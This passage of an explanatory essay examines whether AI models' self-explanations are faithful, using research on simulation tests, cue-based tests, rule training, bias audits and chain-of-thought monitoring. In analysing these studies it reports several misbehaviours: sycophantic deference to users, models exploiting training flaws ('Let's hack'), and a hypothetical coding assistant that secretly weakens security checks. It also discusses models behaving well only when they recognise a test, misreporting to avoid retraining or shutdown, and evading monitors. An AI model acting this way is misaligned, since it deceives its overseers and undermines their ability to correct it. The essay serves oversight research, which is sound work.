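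In one SNLI example before training, the teacher answered that a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground was not necessarily hiking, because he might be on a street. The student inferred that the answer would change if the man were on a mountain trail, but it stayed the same. After training, the teacher's explanation was that the man might just be standing, and the student predicted correctly. This explanation fits both answers, but so would others, such as a general tendency to avoid firm conclusions.

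Karvonen and colleagues take the contrast between the two kinds of test as a sign that results with cues may overstate how well such methods work in general. Training on one kind of counterfactual did not improve results on the other. A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. When they put the cue in the second question instead of the first, the teacher had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it, and could only guess which cue to discuss. When the cue is in the first question, the teacher can succeed by learning the narrower skill of noticing a remark that favours one answer and stating whether it followed that remark.

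That skill was harder to train for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B directly on such cues, its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly, and the cues did change 18% of its answers. A general ability to detect what had influenced its answers should have worked for both kinds of cue.

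### Three ways to raise the score

When training raises the student's accuracy, the explanation may describe the teacher better than it did before. The teacher may instead have changed so that its behaviour fits the explanation. Or the two models may have developed a code, in which certain words signal what to predict regardless of their ordinary meaning.

An example from Hase and Potts shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving for the morning, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Gpt-oss-120b answered "no", but it answered "yes" when the user gave no opinion. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but based the answer on eating the donut being minor and at most rude. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then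 added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered "no", but the student could now predict that it would answer "yes" if the user gave no opinion.

The original model may have always deferred to the user, and training made its explanations disclose this. But the user's opinion may instead have made the act seem less serious to the model. In that case, "minor" accurately described a judgement that the user had swayed. Training would then have replaced that process with one in which the model reaches its own verdict and then overrules it. The new explanation would be true only of the trained model.

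Training may have introduced this pattern. After training, Qwen3-235B's reasoning took the same form on a question about arson that came with a professor's opinion. It gave arguments for one answer, stated that answer as the intended choice, and then switched to the professor's. Both models had been trained on rewritten reasoning that explicitly attributed the answer to the cue, so the shared form may reflect the rewriting more than how either model originally decided.

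A private code is less likely here, because the student responded to the sentence about adjusting the response in line with its ordinary English meaning. The student's parameters also stayed fixed, so it could not learn a code together with the teacher, as the jointly trained models of Hase and colleagues could. The teacher could still have learned phrases that happen to raise this student's accuracy. There are only two possible answers, so any phrase that reliably accompanied a change of answer could be enough for the student to predict the new one.

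The answer depended on the user's opinion under all three possibilities, so the student's correct prediction is not evidence that the model first chose "yes" and then changed its answer.

### Training the explanation and the behaviour separately

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained explanations and behaviour separately, which makes it easier to see what each contributes. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote short rules describing how it handled types of request, such as those that invite discrimination. A jury of eight prompted models judged whether the teacher's responses followed the rules. One version of the training rewarded rules that fitted the responses, and another rewarded responses that fitted the rules. A separate student then predicted whether the teacher would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

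| Training | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −9% | 70.6% |
| Rules only | 73.2% | 81% | 94.9% |
| Responses only | 78.5% | −29% | 72.3% |

Training the responses made the teacher safer, cutting the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. It also made the teacher easier to predict without the rule, which lowered the NSG even though accuracy with the rule rose slightly. The original rules were vague, so fitting responses to them made the teacher more cautious in general, which a student could expect without seeing the rules. Training the rules and responses together brought the NSG to 66% and cut the share of successful harmful requests to 3.5%. Pres and colleagues point out that the NSG was designed to compare explanations of fixed behaviour. The 66% figure alone could not show how much the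 rules had improved and how much the teacher had changed.

The 81% from training only the rules may not reflect better descriptions, because some of the rules were odd. After training, the model's stated limits on requests about AI's capabilities, identity and control by humans were instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide and physical harm. The model then agreed to write a policy giving an AI assistant final say over a company's projects. The rule correctly implied that the model would comply, but only because it listed extreme harms that had little to do with the request. If the model complied with almost all of the 400 borderline requests, a note saying so might have helped the student as much.

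In earlier attempts, the rules often became statements such as "be safe", which are compatible with almost any response. Pres and colleagues discouraged this by asking for specific criteria and using jurors with conflicting ethical views. They had less success with Qwen3-8B, which refused so rarely that they had few refusals to test whether a rule correctly separated the requests it would refuse from those it would answer.

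Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that training can improve a description. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 40 of these coins, they never told the model the probability. Instead they rewarded it for stating a probability that fitted its own simulated flips, while a penalty kept the flips from changing. They scored the stated probabilities by R², which is 1 if they are all correct and 0 if they are no better than giving the average for every coin. Training raised R² from −0.40 to 0.60. For ten coins left out of this training, R² reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90.

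Here the researchers knew the right answers and kept the behaviour nearly fixed, so the improvement is hard to explain by a change in the teacher or by a code. But a coin's probability of heads describes only the model's outputs, not how the network produces them.

### Evidence that would separate the outcomes

To find out whether the teacher changed, researchers can keep a copy of the original and ask the student to predict it from the new explanations. Let A(e, T) be the student's accuracy at predicting teacher T with explanations e, and let 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. The total improvement then splits into two parts:

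A(e₁, T₁) − A(e₀, T₀) = [A(e₁, T₀) − A(e₀, T₀)] + [A(e₁, T₁) − A(e₁, T₀)]

The first bracket is the improvement in predicting the original teacher, and the second is the part that depends on the change in the teacher. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the student reaches only 74% when it uses the new explanations to predict the original teacher. Then better explanations account for 4 points and the change in the teacher for 16. The comparison should include only questions to which both versions of the teacher gave the same original answer. Otherwise, some of the new explanations would support an answer that the original teacher never gave.

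To limit such changes, Hase and Potts included the teacher's answers to the questions without cues in the training material, which helped keep those answers stable. They also found that the weight R affects behaviour. Reasoning can correct the student only when the student's baseline prediction is wrong, and with cues this usually means that the cue changed the teacher's answer. Giving these cases extra weight therefore trains the teacher both to admit the cue's influence and to be influenced by it. A weight above 5 could make cues more influential, while 5 kept their influence roughly constant in the larger models. A constant overall rate is reassuring, but the cues could still be changing the answers to different questions than before.

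Another safeguard is to penalize changes in the model's ordinary behaviour during training. Karvonen and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would affect its responses. Its ordinary behaviour still changed, but only about as much as it would from storing its weights at lower precision.

A teacher may give all the same answers after training but reach them differently, so the donut example needs a different test. Researchers could cut off the trained model's reasoning just before it turns to the user's opinion and ask for an answer. If the model answers "yes", its stated decision to defer is a real step in reaching "no". If it still answers "no", the opinion must have influenced it in some other way. To find out whether the original model also reached "yes" first, researchers would have to look for that "yes" in its activations and test whether changing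 it affects the final answer.

A code between teacher and student should stop working when someone rewords the explanations but keeps their meaning. Researchers could test for this by having another model paraphrase the explanations, or by giving them to people and to students that took no part in the training. If the explanations help only the original student, and only in their original wording, the improvement probably depends on something other than their meaning.

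Testing with new students can also reveal explanations that are persuasive but wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on written reports of what had caused their behaviour, the models' explanations helped the weakest of five students and misled the strongest. The explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false, and the strong students would have predicted better from the conversation alone. The models had learned to imitate the reports rather than to raise a student's accuracy, but if a weak student had provided the reward, training would have reinforced the same explanations.

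## What a simulation gain can support in oversight

A simulation gain is direct evidence that an explanation can help a hospital predict what a model will decide about its next patients. It is weaker evidence that the same explanation can help a regulator find out whether the model used a patient's race, and very little evidence that it can help an engineer decide which part of the network to change.

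### Forecasting decisions on familiar inputs

Someone who just wants to forecast a model's decisions needs only behavioural predictiveness. A loan broker who wrongly believes that the table lender counts conditions will still tell clients correctly whether they will get a loan.

For forecasting a model's answers, students' accuracy with explanations matters more than the gain. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, students who read GPT-5.2's explanations correctly predicted about 82% of its answers. A hospital with forecasts that accurate would be wrong about the model's answer for nearly one patient in five. If the hospital can run the model on a new patient, it should do that instead. Forecasts are useful when it can't, for example when staff are deciding whether to buy the system.

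Forecasts also get worse as new cases differ more from the explained one. When Mayne and colleagues raised the limit on how many features could differ between the two inputs from one to three and then to five, Qwen3-32B's NSG fell each time. Explanations also helped much less on the moral dilemmas than on the diabetes questions, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had an NSG of −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues find these gaps hard to interpret because the datasets differ in so many ways. A hospital should therefore test the explanations on its own kind of records instead of relying on an average over other datasets.

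A model's stated confidence can help users decide which explanations to rely on. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence, 8.9 when it reported medium and 2.9 when it reported low. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. Across all the models, high-confidence answers were right less often than low-confidence ones, matching the recorded outcome 57% of the time compared with 68%.

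### Failures inside a positive average

All 18 models had a positive average gain, yet some of their explanations left all five students with the wrong prediction. The table shows how often this happened for the ten models whose rates Mayne and colleagues list.

| Teacher | NSG | Explanations after which all five students were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
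| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Qwen 3 32B has the highest NSG in the table, but Gemini 3 Flash has the fewest failures of this kind. The label "highly misleading" may overstate how much the explanations contributed to these failures, because some of the students would have been wrong without them.

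The five students tended to be wrong on the same cases. On average, each was wrong about GPT-5.2 in 18% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong in about one case in 5,000, but they were all wrong in about one in 13. Having more reviewers read the same explanation would therefore add little protection.

GPT-5.2's dilemma about the four men and four women was one of these cases. The men were in a car with failed brakes, heading for a barrier, and the women were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 explained that the car should not swerve because staying on course is generally better and a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians, even ones crossing illegally. Mayne and colleagues summarize this as a principle of not taking active measures, although in the full transcripts that phrase comes from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude made the same choices as GPT-5.2,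 and both switched to swerving after the researchers swapped the genders.

Both models spared the women each time. A preference for saving women would explain this, but neither model gave gender as a reason, and one pair of answers is too little to establish such a preference. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that choosing by gender would be discrimination and that it was picking a case arbitrarily. To check whether the choice was arbitrary, researchers would have to ask the question many times, with the genders both as written and swapped, and see whether GPT-5.2 spared each group equally often.

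### Checking for a forbidden feature

Mayne and colleagues give the example of a hiring model whose explanation includes the claim that it does not consider gender or race. A reader would expect its decision to stay the same if the applicant's gender or race were different. That expectation is about the model's outputs, so a behavioural test can check it, but an average simulation gain is a poor way to check it.

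Suppose that gender determines 1% of a model's decisions and the model's explanations never mention it. Mentioning gender in the explanations would raise a student's accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the test changed the gender in every pair of applications. But an auditor who resubmitted 1,000 applications with only the gender changed would expect about ten decisions to reverse. The auditor doesn't need the model's explanations for this test. The explanations may suggest other features to check, but if they don't mention a feature, that is no reason to skip testing it.

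An income prediction by Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk. The model predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994, mainly because she was an executive. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. When the woman was Black and divorced, but otherwise the same, the model predicted that she earned less. Race and marital status changed together, so Mayne and colleagues cannot tell which one mattered. Changing them separately, and repeating each question to rule out chance, would show which one did.

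Mayne and colleagues also checked whether explanations tend to hide social bias. On the income questions, explanations were about 1.6 times as likely to mislead all five students when the person's education changed as when it didn't. For race, sex and age, the ratio was about 1. The researchers conclude that most failures come from difficulty explaining relevant features rather than from hiding social bias. That is reassuring about explanations on average, but the explanation of a particular decision could still hide bias.

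The explanations helped less when the test was about stereotypes. On questions designed to reveal social bias, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. A language model helped write the altered questions in this test, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

An auditor who changes only one field can also miss a model's use of indirect evidence of a forbidden feature. If a hiring model infers gender from a first name or a women's college, changing only the stated gender may not change its decision. The auditor has to change those clues as well, or look for a representation of gender inside the network and test its influence on the decision.

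Software can do some of this checking. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* describes a system in which a language model drafts an explanation of another model and splits it into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, the system edits the input, runs the other model again and removes the claim if the result contradicts it. The researchers tested the system on programs trained to play a survival game. With these checks, 46% of the predictions that followed from the explanations were correct, compared with 17% without them and 18% when the language model was only asked to reflect on its draft. But the system checks only what the draft claims, so it would not discover a forbidden feature that the draft left out.

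### Telling an applicant why a bank refused credit

US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision in an adverse action notice, a rule that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Shanklin and colleagues cite the regulation's official interpretation, which requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

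The law therefore requires less than an account of the model's algorithm. Ann had no missed payments but met neither of the other two conditions. Both the counting lender and the table lender could truthfully notify her that her income was not steady and her debt was too high.

Yet a high simulation gain would not make a notice accurate. The bank that judged applicants by income but cited their postcodes achieved an NSG of 83%, though a notice naming the postcode would be false. The lender has to name the factors its model used, even if other factors predict its decisions just as well. Testing a notice therefore means changing the named factors, one at a time and in combination, and measuring the effect on the applicant's score.

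Shanklin and colleagues also note that one purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. A lender that could give an innocent reason in place of the real one would escape this pressure. Another purpose is to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. In the earlier example, the notice left out high use of credit because the scoring method split a joint effect between two factors. If the applicant's credit use had been recorded incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

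Ranking reasons by how much correcting each one would help can also fail. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so this ranking would give neither any weight.

The choice of comparison also affects which reasons come first. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method by comparing the applicant with a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison near the passing score because it shows applicants where they fell short of approval.

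The US consumer finance regulator stated in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply. A 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from the regulation and kept the requirement to send notices.

### Repairing a fault

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. The car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe it will look for why the system detected nothing, when the fault is in its classification.

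This explanation could get a perfect score on a simulation test. Either fault could leave the car driving on, so a student who believes that the car saw nothing would correctly predict that it won't brake. But the engineers need to know how the car will behave after they change it. Simulation accuracy measures predictions about the unmodified model, and two models with the same outputs can respond differently to the same repair.

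Some repairs don't require knowing the mechanism. Engineers could collect the scenes in which the car fails, add them to the training data and check whether the new version brakes. A student's predictions might help them find such scenes. But to edit one part of the network, the engineers need evidence that this part causes the fault. Barez and colleagues recommend gathering that evidence with methods such as activation patching.

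Researchers often skip this step, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Ruling out a hidden aim

The hardest use is to show that a model has no aim it conceals. Suppose a coding assistant explains that it always follows the company's security rules, but weakens a security check on 1 task in 100,000. If a tester draws n tasks at random and the model departs from its explanation at a rate r, then

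chance of at least one departure in the test = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If departures occur at a rate of r = 1/100,000, a tester who runs n = 7,000 tasks, the number of input pairs in Mayne and colleagues' main test, has about a 7% chance of meeting at least one. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 tasks.

A test without any failures also leaves a lot of room. The highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures is approximately

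upper limit = 3/n

For 7,000 tasks, the limit is about 0.04%. An assistant that performed a million tasks a day could depart from its explanation in about 400 of them and still be within that limit.

The problem would be even harder to detect in an average. A departure on 1 task in 100,000 changes a student's accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's gain, which has a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 10.3 points. At GPT-5.2's rate, all five students would be wrong after about 540 of 7,000 explanations, and a reviewer would have to find the one dangerous case among these ordinary failures.

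Testers are more likely to catch a model departing from its explanation if they test situations where they suspect it will. If it departs in 1 of every 1,000 such situations, a test of 7,000 of them will almost certainly catch it. But if the model misbehaves only in a situation that no tester thinks of, more tests of the usual kind won't help.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Mayne and colleagues had three language models check more than 145,000 explanations for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the teacher had noticed it was in an artificial scenario. Only six explanations showed strong signs according to at least one of the three. Gemini 3 Pro recognized the diabetes dataset in four of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 objected in the other two that a moral dilemma was artificial.

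That count includes only awareness that showed in the text, and a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. If the coding assistant recognized 90% of tests and behaved well in those, the chance of catching it in 7,000 tasks would fall from 7% to 0.7%, and to zero if it recognized all of them.

A model also has little incentive to misreport why it diagnosed heart disease, but it might have one if an honest explanation would lead its developer to retrain it or shut it down. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has such an incentive, and describe their datasets as only tangentially related to AI safety. A high NSG on medical records therefore does not establish that a model's explanations would be faithful when it has an incentive to misreport.

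Looking inside the network could in principle reveal an aim that has not yet affected any output. But the tracing method used on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, far too few to rule out such an aim.

### Reading a model's reasoning for warning signs

Finding a hidden aim is easier than ruling one out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) proposes an automated monitor that reads models' chains of thought and flags suspicious ones. When models exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data, their chains of thought often show this openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that catches some of these cases is useful even if the chain of thought leaves out much of the model's computation.

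Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its written reasoning. The model may tend to reason in writing, though this tendency could disappear. Or the task may be too hard to do without writing. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing something down, so the text serves as working memory for long reasoning. A plan that requires such reasoning would have to pass through the text, though not necessarily in a form that people understand.

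A harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe when the task does not require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that some dangerous acts take little reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models are increasingly able to work without a chain of thought, which is already casting doubt on chain-of-thought monitoring, but argues that training can help preserve it.

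The text that best supports forecasts may not be the best place to look for misconduct. In the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for users had a higher NSG than chains of thought, which were about five times as long. But developers train models to make their answers, including the explanations in them, look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues see chains of thought as more revealing because training often rewards only the final result. An overseer who chose between the two texts by NSG alone might discard the one more likely to reveal misconduct.

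*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitorability a concrete alternative to faithfulness. It scores legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Neither score requires the text to match the model's internal computation.

### How much to rely on self-explanations

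Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are imperfect but too informative to discard, and that they complement other methods. Barez and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are not enough to understand a model and need further checks. These positions are compatible, and Noah Siegel is an author of both papers. Both groups would let a hospital use explanations to form expectations, but neither recommends relying on them alone when a mistake could be catastrophic.

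Researchers disagree about what counts as a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues require it to be sound reasoning, to affect the conclusion and to include all the relevant causes. Under the first requirement, a model's honest report of a bad argument would be unfaithful. A regulator investigating that model would still want the honest report, so it makes more sense to judge the quality of the reasoning separately from faithfulness.

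The requirement to include all relevant causes is also disputed. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers planted an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned using the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network. For some models, more than half of the flagged chains of thought were faithful by other measures.

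Whether an omission matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone predicting a model's answers can tolerate a missing cause that rarely changes them. But if the model used race, an explanation that omits race is no help to someone checking for that, even if everything in it is true.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest that a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would treat the text as an argument to evaluate rather than as a report of how the model reached its view.

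Under their proposal, faithfulness still matters when the reader acts on a claim about the model. A doctor can check a cited blood test against the patient's records, and the test is relevant whether or not the model used it. But a rejected loan applicant who pays off a debt because it appears in the explanation of a bank model's decision is relying on a claim about the model. If that claim is false, the applicant may still not get the loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is compatible with treating explanations as mere arguments if their warning is applied to cases like the applicant's.

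### What developers report

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stated that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It had previously measured faithfulness with planted hints, but dropped the measure for Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the hints reliably.

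NSG could fill part of this gap, and developers could also calculate it during training. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. NSG was flat or fell during the initial training on large amounts of text, then generally rose during the later training that turned the model into an assistant. For the score to be useful in oversight, developers would also need to report results for each subject and the share of explanations that are highly misleading.

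Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish measures of monitorability in system cards, along with their methods and limitations, and to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. They add that a monitor's accuracy alone does not show whether it will prevent harm, because a model may be trying to evade the monitor.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A simulation test on patient records and income data would probably not have revealed how models behave in such unusual situations.
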